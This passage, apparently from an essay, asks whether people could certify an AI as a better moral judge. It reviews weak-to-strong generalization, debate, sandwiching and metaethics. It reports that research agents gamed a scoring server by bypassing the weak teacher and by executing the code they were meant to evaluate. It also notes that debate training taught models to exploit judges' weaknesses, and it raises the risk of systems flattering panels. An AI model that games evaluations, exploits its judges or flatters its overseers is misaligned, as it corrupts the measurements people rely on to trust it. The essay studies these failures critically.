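| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
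| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The last task is closest to the panel's, because developers use such predictions to teach chatbots what people approve of. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. Their models are now old, but later researchers still use their design and measure.

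### The moral questions among the tasks

Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. In one dataset, the model reads a request followed by an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid. In another, it decides whether a judgment of someone's character is correct. Burns and colleagues labeled the datasets with numbers in their charts for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how well the students did on the moral ones.

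EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets. But on three of the ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, where 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones, so there was no gap left for the student to recover. A model as small as the supervisor is unlikely to be a nearly flawless moral judge, so these datasets are probably too easy or contain some pattern that gives the answers away.

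A harder version of the same test wouldn't measure superior moral judgment. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, describes it as a test of whether a system can predict basic human ethical judgments. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used another part of ETHICS and asked its models whether "a normal (American) person" would find an action acceptable. A student that recovered the whole gap on that task would have learned to predict American opinion better than its teacher. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) adds that the datasets don't test the moral theories they are named after. The deontology questions, for example, test whether a model can follow certain rules, which a utilitarian could also follow.

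*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2024) extends the experiment to other subjects that involve values. It also trains the supervisor on correct answers, so someone had to decide beforehand which remarks were toxic.

### Why the student can do better

A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a panel labels 25 cases similar to the nurse's, all with the same correct verdict, and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A student that treats the cases alike and gives them all the majority label has a more than 99.9% chance of being right. Burns and colleagues tested this by reversing correct labels at random. Their students became substantially more accurate than the labels they learned from.

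The other explanation is that the student has already learned most of what it needs. A large model has learned a lot about sentiment, grammar or science from pretraining, and the labels only have to indicate which task it should perform. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient to a model when the model already represents it clearly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) goes further and argues that pretraining is essential, because without it label noise prevents the strong model from learning the task.

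Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combine the two ideas in a mathematical analysis of simple models. They prove that a student can correct for a teacher that has fitted its data too closely, and that the student can outperform the teacher if its built-in biases suit the task better. The student can also learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and use its pretraining to learn harder ones that the teacher can't capture.

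Training on weak labels rewards the student for reproducing them, mistakes included. As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of 0), so the method relies on the student imitating imperfectly. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students had copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report the same problem in mathematics. They found that discarding wrong labels can also discard the better questions, so they improved both the labels and the questions, and some of their students then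 recovered the whole gap.

A student copies more of its supervisor's errors when those errors are easier to predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues used a supervisor that relied on only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its reasoning exactly. The student improved very little on the supervisor. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student for confidence, which had given a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, gave 0.046 in this test.

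Moral supervision may resemble these tests more than the successful experiments. A student could average out a panel's careless mistakes, but the mistakes that come from the panel's culture are systematic, and a language model has read them many times. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy a human supervisor more easily than the students in these experiments copied a small model.

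"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns that its students had an unfair advantage. The student of a very weak language model had been trained on text by people far more able than its teacher, so the right answers, or something close to them, were already in its training data. If some moral verdicts are better than any that people have reached, a model can't have learned them from human text. The AlexNet experiment is more encouraging, because the student was pretrained without labels and still outperformed its teacher. But that student was pretrained on many pictures, and dogs look different from cats, whereas it's less clear what data could teach a model how much honesty matters.

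### When disagreement measures the improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that seems to offer the panel exactly what it needs. They consider tasks in which the answers are numbers, and measure error by the average squared distance from the correct answer. They call the distance between the student and the teacher, measured in the same way, the misfit. Under certain assumptions,

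student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The student therefore outperforms its teacher by at least as much as they disagree. The teacher can measure this disagreement without the correct answers.

Suppose the panel rates how wrong an act is from 0 to 10. It gives the nurse's lie a 7 and the same lie by a doctor a 3. The system can't represent any moral difference between a nurse and a doctor, so it has to give both lies the same rating, and the closest it can get to the panel's ratings is 5 and 5. If the correct ratings are 4 and 4, the errors are as follows:

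- The panel's error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5.
- The misfit is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4.
- The system's error is (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1, which is exactly 5 − 4.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Of all the sets of answers the student could give, training picks the one closest to the teacher's. If the correct set is one the student could give, the trained student's answers are closer to it than the teacher's are.

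The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Error is squared distance.
- The student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that it could also learn any weighted average of two functions that it could learn.
- The correct function is one of them.
- Training finds the function that fits the teacher's answers best.

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem. The same inequality holds with high probability, but with extra error terms that shrink as the student comes closer to being able to represent the correct function and as the number of examples grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the student's functions form a convex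 set.

If the panel knew that the assumptions held, it could certify the system as its superior from their disagreement alone. But the assumption that the correct answers are within the student's reach is a moral one. Suppose the two lies really do differ, because the family had begged the nurse, but not the doctor, for the plain truth. The correct ratings might then be the panel's own, 7 and 3. The panel's error would be 0 and the system's 4, but the misfit would still be 4. Because the panel would see the same disagreement in both cases, it would have to decide whether the family's request made a moral difference to tell them apart.

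Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among several weak teachers by deploying the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. This works in their experiments because they can measure the teacher's true error, but a panel that could measure its own true error would have little need for the theorem.

### Training without the weak labels

If a system might copy the errors in a panel's labels, it could be trained without those labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a method in which a model produces its own labels and then improves them. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every question, and the procedure resolves any contradictions. The procedure then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on the labels of all but one group, and has it relabel the group left out. After many rounds,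 the labels tend not to conflict, and the model can usually predict them from one another. On one task where people were right 60% of the time, the method reached 80% accuracy. It failed when the concept the researchers wanted was not already salient to the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines a model's answers as coherent if the pretrained model assigns them a high probability when taken together. The theory treats the pretrained model as the best available guide to which answers belong together because it was trained on an enormous amount of data.

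In ethics this would be a kind of automated reflective equilibrium, so Richard Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium applies. If most of what a model has read treats the suffering of farm animals as unimportant, the most coherent set of labels will probably do so too. EleutherAI similarly expects that a model trained repeatedly on its own improved labels will, in the limit, settle on whatever pattern is most salient to it, whether or not that pattern is relevant to the task.

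The panel might also not notice if this happened. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and without those labels nobody can measure how well the methods work. Good results on standard benchmarks may therefore overstate how well a method works where it is most needed, and its failure may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

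Another way to avoid bad labels is to label only the easy questions and hope that the model generalises to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. They trained models only on puzzles below a chosen rating, such as 800, and tested them on harder ones. The training improved the models' results on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as before or slightly worse. In language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples usually helped.

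In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of generalisation to argue that people could supervise superhuman systems. They say that as long as the gap in ability is moderate, a system can extend what it has learned, as a pupil who knows addition can learn multiplication. But multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so addition determines the right answers. The panel could train a system only on clear moral cases, such as the wrongness of tormenting the grieving family for fun. A system that forbids all lies and one that permits merciful lies could both get every clear case right and still disagree about the nurse. The panel could also be mistaken about the clear cases, since many people once thought slavery was clearly acceptable.

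### AI agents that look for better methods

AI systems might find a training method that works reliably if people can't. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a slightly different starting suggestion, a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results, and a server that returned the PGR of every method it tried. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the most promising known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

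Their best method also did well on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues still conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

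Unlike the panel, the agents had a server that stored the right answers and reported after each attempt whether they were getting closer. They also exploited it. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to evaluate and read off the result. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they knew what the task was meant to measure.

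To set up the same search for moral judgment, a panel would have to replace the server with something else. If it used its own verdicts, the agents would spend their 800 hours looking for methods that produced agreement with the panel, and would probably find very effective ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten other problems, such as deception and flattery, which public benchmarks already measure. This extends the approach to morally important behaviour, but only where someone has already found a way to measure it.

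### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate tries to improve the weak judge's decisions rather than work around its mistakes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge choose between them. They hoped that exposing a falsehood would be easier than defending one consistently. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone might still see it once the other side pointed it out.

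*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate and reports mixed results. Debate helped judges in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Their finding is more relevant here because the panel and its system have read the same description of the nurse's case. A 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the panel is still trying to find out whether this is true of its system.

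A debater's skill can also help it defend a wrong answer. In their paper on superalignment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates between another copy of GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4-Turbo. The judge was right 74% of the time when the stronger debater defended the correct answer, but only 57% of the time when the stronger debater defended a wrong one.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In others, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly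 after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The mainstream judges and the sceptics both gained about seven points from debate.

About 63% of the judges' changes of mind after a debate were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with about 48% after consultancy. A judge who changed their mind after hearing a single adviser was therefore slightly more likely to have moved away from the truth than towards it. A panel that changes its mind about the nurse after hearing only its system's arguments is in a similar position, and would do better to hear both sides. But the researchers could tell corrections from mistakes only because experts had checked the claims against scientific papers.

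Carro and colleagues, who had earlier tested debate on moral questions with an AI judge, ran a larger study with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy had no such effect. This is a clear improvement, but guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the gain there was small and could easily have been due to chance.

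Weaker AI judges gained less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also tried panels of several AI judges who discussed the debate before deciding. When the judges were all alike, correct minorities abandoned the right answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted it, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. A panel of ethicists with similar training may therefore want to record its members' views before they discuss a debate.

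Developers can also use debates to train models, with the judge's decision as the reward. In the work Carro and colleagues review, this training made models more accurate in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Other researchers argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. If a panel cared too little about animals, for example, training would teach the debaters to appeal to that prejudice.

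### Producing a better judge and knowing it

In all these experiments that measure accuracy, someone has answers that the weak supervisor doesn't. Burns and colleagues used them to train the supervisor, find the ceiling and score the student. They also used them to improve their methods, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to test the results. They found that stopping the training at the right moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers, so they called this cheating.

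AlexNet had no such answers. If both models had been graded against AlexNet's own labels, AlexNet would have scored 100% and its student less, even though the student was right more often. The experiments therefore show that a judge can produce a better judge than itself, but they don't refute the sceptic's claim that the judge can't learn this by comparing verdicts. EleutherAI similarly says that even if a superhuman model happens to generalise in the right direction, someone has to verify this, and that requires something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

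In nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues studied, the student beat its supervisor, which gives the panel some reason to think that a system trained on its verdicts is probably better than the panel. But the researchers had chosen students that were more capable than their supervisors, and had confirmed this by training them on correct answers. If a student trained that way scores no higher than its supervisor, there is no gap to recover. The panel can't assume that a language model has a better grasp than the panel of how to weigh honesty against kindness, because that is what the analogy was supposed to establish.

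The panel also can't estimate the student's accuracy from how often they agree, because a student trained on the panel's verdicts may have learned the panel's mistakes.

### Letting experts hold the answers

Researchers sometimes supply the missing answers with a method called sandwiching. People without expertise supervise a capable model, and experts who took no part in the supervision then grade the result. The non-experts stand in for humanity supervising a superhuman system, and the experts provide the answers that humanity wouldn't have. Laypeople might use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors would then grade the answers.

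According to Kim and colleagues, such supervision works only if the model knows more than the non-experts and the non-experts can still evaluate a proposed answer almost correctly, even though they couldn't have produced it. The second condition means that the average gap |*U*ₕ − *U*| must be small, where *U* is the true value of an answer and *U*ₕ is the value the human assigns to it. This is a large assumption in ethics, and the escalating ladder depends on it too.

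A moral version might have ordinary people supervise the system and ethicists grade it. The ethicists would have to be better judges than the people they replace, which brings back the credentials problem. But their marks wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose the supervisors are right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, which gives a PGR of 50%. If the ethicists are right only 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of everyone else's, they will score the three at 56%, 65% and 74%. The PGR is still 50%, because random errors in the answer key shrink both gaps by the same proportion.

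Errors that the ethicists share with a model do far more harm. Imagine 100 cases in which the ethicists are wrong about 20, all concerning farm animals. The supervisors match the ethicists' answers in 60 cases, and a model that trained on those answers matches all 100. Two students get 70 of the other 80 cases right but differ about the animals:

| Student | Matches with the ethicists | PGR by the ethicists' answers | Cases actually right |
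|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the ethicists' view of animals | 90 | 75% | 70 |
| Is right about animals | 70 | 25% | 90 |

Researchers who used the ethicists' answers to choose a training method would choose the one that produced the worse student. They would have good evidence that laypeople can train a system to judge as ethicists do, but no evidence that ethicists could train one to judge better than ethicists do.

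### Letting the present grade the past

Past changes in moral opinion could provide a larger gap between supervisor and grader. Researchers could take a model trained only on texts from before, say, 1750, like the one proposed earlier for testing whether models repeat their sources' opinion of slavery. They could then train it further on labels that reflect the moral views of that time and grade it by present views.

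This experiment could help the panel estimate how often a model is right when it disagrees with the panel, a figure the panel has so far had to assume. Suppose the student departs from the labels from 1750 in 60 cases, and present-day graders side with the student in 45 of them. If a current model trained on the panel's verdicts by the same method also departed from them in 60 cases, the panel would have some reason to expect the model to be right in about 45. By the earlier arithmetic, the model would then be 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

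The estimate assumes that present views are better than those of 1750 on the questions in the test, which is a moral judgment. It also assumes that the next improvement in moral opinion will resemble the last. If people came to reject slavery mainly because of arguments that a careful reader could have pieced together in 1750, a model trained only on older books might reject it too. If they changed their minds because enslaved people rebelled and testified to what had happened to them, the model would lack that evidence, and we could infer little from its failure about what a current model could do.

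The graders would also give the student credit only for reaching moral views that we already hold. If it condemned something that people accepted in 1750 and still accept today, they would mark this as a mistake, even though it might be the student's best insight.

Researchers would also soon run out of test cases. If they tried hundreds of training methods and kept the one that best reproduced the change of opinion about slavery, they would need other changes in moral opinion to find out whether it had succeeded by luck. A method that only guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of predicting the direction of six independent changes. But six independent changes are hard to find, since some of the same people campaigned against slavery and for women's rights, often using the same arguments.

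## What competence means and who must accept the certificate

Present-day graders can mark moral verdicts from 1750 wrong only by assuming that today's views are better. What "better" means depends on what makes a moral verdict correct, a question the panel has so far been able to leave aside. Philosophers disagree about the answer, and no experiment will settle it. But their answers affect what a more competent judge would be better at, and can even affect which of two judges is more competent.

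Suppose in 20 of its 60 disputes with the system, the panel would adopt the system's verdict if it knew every relevant fact and reflected for long enough. In another 25, the panel would keep its own verdict however long it reflected, but the system is right if there are moral facts independent of human opinion. In the last 15, the panel is right by either standard. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone would accept, the system is right in 45 disputes and leads by 7.5 percentage points over the 400 dilemmas. If the correct verdict is the one the panel would accept after ideal reflection, the system is right in only 20, and the panel leads by five points.

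### Truths that nobody would accept

Prabhpal Singh defines moral realism as the view that moral statements can be true or false, that some of them are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative realism, so two people who call themselves realists may be defending different claims.

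Singh's third claim makes the 25 cases possible. Perhaps insect suffering matters so much that most farming is wrong, but no argument could ever convince humans of this. A system might still know it. What people agree on can therefore be further from the truth on a realist view than on any other, and the panel would find it very hard to tell such a system from one that had made a new kind of mistake.

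Realism suits the calculations based on patterns of agreement and the consistency checks, because both assume that each case has a right answer. But it weakens the reply that people can recognise better reasoning than their own. The system's arguments could persuade the panel in the 20 cases, but never in the 25. Richard Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium, that fitting beliefs together doesn't make them true, also still applies in full.

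### Verdicts we would accept on reflection

Other theories tie moral truth to what people would accept if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Constructivists, for example, hold that moral claims are true because they follow from the practical commitments of those who make them. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, one version of which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

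On such theories, judges have some authority over the standard, but ignorance or poor reflection can still make their present verdicts wrong. One judge can also be better than another. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath says in an interview with Pierson and Gibert (*Sarah McGrath*) that some people would be better at carrying out a constructivist's procedure, just as some are better at mathematics.

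This most strengthens the reply about recognising better reasoning. If the panel changes its mind about the nurse after hearing the system's reasons, and would stand by the change under ideal conditions, then the system was right. Brandt's objection becomes much weaker, because there is no truth beyond what a fully informed and fully coherent outlook supports. Some apparent shared errors are also not errors. For example, favouring one's own child over a stranger's isn't a bias if everyone would still do it after ideal reflection. But errors that people share because they all lack the same facts are still errors.

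The panel's changes of mind could serve as a rough track record for the system. Suppose the panel reflected for a year on a random sample of its disputes with the system, without hearing the system's arguments, and came to agree with the system in most of them. A realist would treat this only as evidence that the system is more competent, and as weak evidence if human reflection is unreliable, but someone who identifies moral truth with ideal acceptance would treat it as a rough measurement of competence itself.

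A test based on a year's reflection is rough because that reflection may be far from ideal. A theory that appeals to ideal judges also has to say what "ideal" means. Years of calm reflection might not change the mind of a slaveholder who already accepts every fact about the people he owns. If the theory's defender adds that ideal judges must care about everyone, she is using a moral judgment to set the standard, and the slaveholder will reject it.

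### Human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* applies a similar standard to AI. He thinks that people use philosophy to decide how to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AI systems will have to do this constantly. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still want an AI to do it in a way they would recognise as their own. Carlsmith therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also objectively correct.

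He distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability by default, since a superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics. He therefore worries more about the disposition. The panel's year of reflection would mainly test the ability, because a system could predict the panel's considered verdicts perfectly and still base its advice on something else.

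Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be perfect. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might still be honest in every case that matters. He is more worried about manipulation. A highly capable system may foresee that people will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it words the question, so it can't find out what they regard as manipulative simply by asking them. This is awkward for any theory that relies on what people would accept, because acceptance obtained by manipulation shouldn't count. To decide which acceptance counts, the panel needs a view about manipulation, and the system may be the better judge of that moral question.

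Carlsmith's proposals include collecting excellent examples of people reasoning through real cases, studying how AI systems revise their ethical views when they have the chance to reflect, and inspecting how they reach their conclusions. He thinks researchers can make real progress this way. But he concedes that they never get empirical feedback on ethics, and that even a lasting consensus might be wrong.

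Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts that people, himself included, are competent enough at philosophy to vouch for the result. He worries that a clever AI could talk people like him into any conclusion. He suggests, among other things, simulating many different civilisations and comparing the philosophical conclusions they reach, but somebody would still have to decide which of them had reasoned well.

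Dai's worry is serious on both kinds of theory. If realism is true, poor philosophers may never find the moral truth. If moral truth is what they would accept under ideal conditions, they may never get close to those conditions, or may mistake talking with a persuasive AI for them. But noticing that one is a poor judge takes less skill than becoming a good one. Nguyen's man knows he is bad at judging racial sensitivity, and that is enough to make him cautious. People who share Dai's doubts could at least refuse to treat being convinced by a system as grounds for certifying it.

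### Verdicts relative to an outlook

Relativists think a verdict is correct only relative to somebody's values, so abortion might be impermissible by one person's values and permissible by another's. One judge can still be more competent than another on this view, because people can be wrong about what their own values require. A panel that values both honesty and kindness may misjudge what they imply, taken together, for the nurse. A system is more competent relative to the panel's values if it makes fewer such mistakes. The certificate then has to name the values as well as the range of cases.

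On this reading, Judith is an excellent candidate because she explains her friend's moral intuitions better than he can, and understanding his outlook is most of the task. If the relevant values belong to a whole culture, tests that reward predicting majority opinion also come closer to measuring moral competence. But on a crude version of cultural relativism, anyone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it was mistaken. On a more plausible version, a society can misapply its own principles, and its critics may understand those principles better than the majority does.

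A future AI system might also have values of its own. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) considers systems that could derive their own moral principles, intend to follow them and revise them on reflection. Lu doesn't think current language models can do this, and argues that existing metaethical theories might need substantial revision to cover systems that could. Such a system might judge without error by its own values and still give the panel very bad advice.

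Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses something like a plan, not a belief. McGrath's example is that someone who calls abortion impermissible expresses a plan never to have one and to try to prevent others from having one. Calling the system a better judge might then express a plan to follow it in some disputes instead of one's own first reaction. The panel could give reasons for this plan, for instance that the system considers more facts and treats similar cases alike. Expressivists have also tried hard to explain talk about moral truth and error, so the panel can still say that it is probably wrong in 45 disputes. But saying so means taking a moral stance that another panel may not share.

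Consistency checks still work for expressivists, since nobody can carry out a plan both to lie to the family and to tell them the truth. Patterns of agreement are much weaker evidence of competence to an expressivist, who will usually explain them by attitudes that the judges share. An error theorist thinks that all moral claims are false, so on that view no judge has superior moral competence to certify.

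### Why ethics has no eye exam

These theories disagree about what a better judge would be like, while McGrath's argument is about how anyone could find one. In a 2008 passage that Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, McGrath says that experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent check that isn't itself very controversial. She thinks ethics has no such check. According to Nguyen, she writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam".

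An eye exam is convincing partly because a patient who misreads the chart can walk up to it and see the letters for herself. In the interview, McGrath gives similar examples. Anyone can find out which weather app is more reliable by going outside, and which cobbler is better by looking at the shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Korsgaard, a Kantian, will reach different moral conclusions, and we can tell which of them is more reliable only by using our own moral judgment.

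In 2008, McGrath also argued that a moral belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are. She thinks this applies to our controversial moral beliefs. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that supporters of gender equality, for example, now have good reason to think that their opponents are more likely to be wrong. If so, a panel needn't treat every dissenting system as its equal. But many people in 1750 would have claimed to have equally good reason to think that a critic of slavery was more likely to be wrong.

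McGrath's later paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), starts from our reluctance to rely on moral experts at all. She illustrates this in the interview with a man who has looked at all the evidence about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he becomes a vegetarian and gives her word as his only reason. This seems odd, though it wouldn't be odd for him to turn left because she has a better sense of direction. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out the puzzle as an argument:

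1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them shouldn't seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to people about morality does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

McGrath doesn't accept the conclusion. Morality has no equivalent of an eye exam, which gives realists part of an answer, because moral experts could exist even if we couldn't tell who they were. She has also suggested that we want to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that taking someone's word for it doesn't give us those reasons. She also doesn't think that rejecting realism solves the puzzle. Most people treat moral questions as having correct answers, so their unease about deferring can't come from a belief that there are none.

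*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another solution. McGrath's puzzle depends on excluding cases in which the adviser knows more facts, is less biased or is less tired, because deferring in those cases seems normal. But two people who are equal in all these respects are peers by a standard definition, and it is odd to defer completely to a peer on any subject. The paper denies only that these cases involve moral experts, not that such experts exist.

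It would be normal for a panel to defer to its system because the system had more information about pain. But a panel that deferred solely because the system was better at weighing honesty against kindness would be in the husband's position. Even if the panel could certify that a system was better at weighing these values, many people would find it strange to act on the certificate.

### Private grounds and a public license

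Nguyen thinks the lack of a moral equivalent of an eye exam doesn't rule out one kind of certificate, a private ground for trust. The teacher who trusts Samantha has such a ground, and it needs to justify only her own trust. A "public license" would be a generally accepted way of evaluating experts, which opponents could use to settle their disputes. Nguyen argues that morality can't have one as long as it is a cognitive island and people disagree about it substantially.

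Strong conservatives and strong liberals can't settle a debate about health care by consulting the same experts, because each side will use its own moral judgment to choose them. Even people who agree on who the experts are may rank them differently, as libertarians and progressives do with economists. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, so opposed groups may not be looking for the same qualities. Nguyen allows that a community with similar moral views could have its own license. A hospital's ethics department might certify a system for its own use, but people who reject the department's outlook wouldn't have to accept the certificate.

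How hard a public license is to obtain also depends on what people would do with it. Some philosophers think that an expert's word should replace our own reasons on a question. Joseph Raz defends this for authorities who are right more often than we are. If the system is right in 45 of the 60 disputes and the panel always follows it, the panel will also be right in 45. If the panel follows it in a random three-quarters of the disputes and rules the other way in the rest, it can expect to be right in only 37 or 38.

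Lackey objects that this leaves people without a defence against an authority they have chosen badly. Someone who regards his pastor as an authority on morals would have to believe the pastor if he said that women are morally inferior to men. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose testimony we weigh against everything else we know. People who disagree about morals can more easily agree to hear the same adviser than to obey the same authority. They may also agree on who understands the arguments. People on both sides of the abortion debate mostly accept that the rights of the mother and the status of the fetus are central. They could jointly certify that a system knows what each side has said about these issues, though this wouldn't show that its verdict on abortion was correct.

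### Could opposed panels certify the same system?

Suppose a conservative panel and a progressive panel judge the same 400 dilemmas, each with two possible verdicts, and disagree on 160 of them. The system gives both panels the same 400 verdicts, so it agrees with exactly one panel in each of the 160 cases. Suppose it agrees with each panel in 80 of them, and rejects the panels' shared verdict in 20 of the other 240.

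Each panel then has 100 disputes with the system, and must believe that the system is right in at least 51 of them to rank it above itself. Even if the conservatives concede all 20 cases in which the system disagrees with both panels, they must still accept that it is right in at least 31 of the 80 in which it sided with the progressives. Likewise, the progressives must concede at least 31 of the 80 in which it sided with the conservatives. The two certificates don't contradict each other, so "impossible" is too strong. But each panel has to admit that its opponents were right in dozens of the cases that divide them, which helps explain why Nguyen is so pessimistic.

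The panels might concede this much after reflection, or because many of their disputes turned out to be about facts. If crime figures settled some cases in the progressives' favour and medical evidence settled others in the conservatives' favour, each panel would have some reason to trust a system that had got the facts right in both sets of cases.

The panels should first check that the system isn't flattering them, which they can do without settling any moral question. If two panels disagree on 40% of cases, they can't both agree with the same set of verdicts more than 80% of the time. So if each reports that the system agreed with it in 90% of cases, the system must have given them different verdicts on some of the same cases.

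Panels that concede nothing may still find the system useful. Scoring by its own verdicts, each panel would give the system 75% and the other panel only 60%. Each would rank the system second, after itself, and might accept it as an arbitrator over the other panel. This would serve much of the practical purpose of a public license, but neither panel would have certified the system as better than itself. A system could reach this position just by choosing verdicts that compromise between the two panels.

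If both panels ranked the system above themselves, a realist could treat this as evidence that the system was the better judge. Their agreement would be stronger evidence than two certificates from like-minded panels, though these two panels could still both be indifferent to farm animals. McGrath says we might think we could identify moral experts if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree. She thinks ethics differs from other subjects in degree, not in kind.

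The agreement would mean more to someone who identifies moral truth with ideal acceptance, because it would suggest that reflection leads people with opposite starting points to similar conclusions. A relativist would conclude only that the same verdicts served both panels' values, and perhaps that those values were less opposed than they seemed. Adding a third panel from another moral tradition would strengthen the evidence, but the system would then have to persuade another group of opponents.
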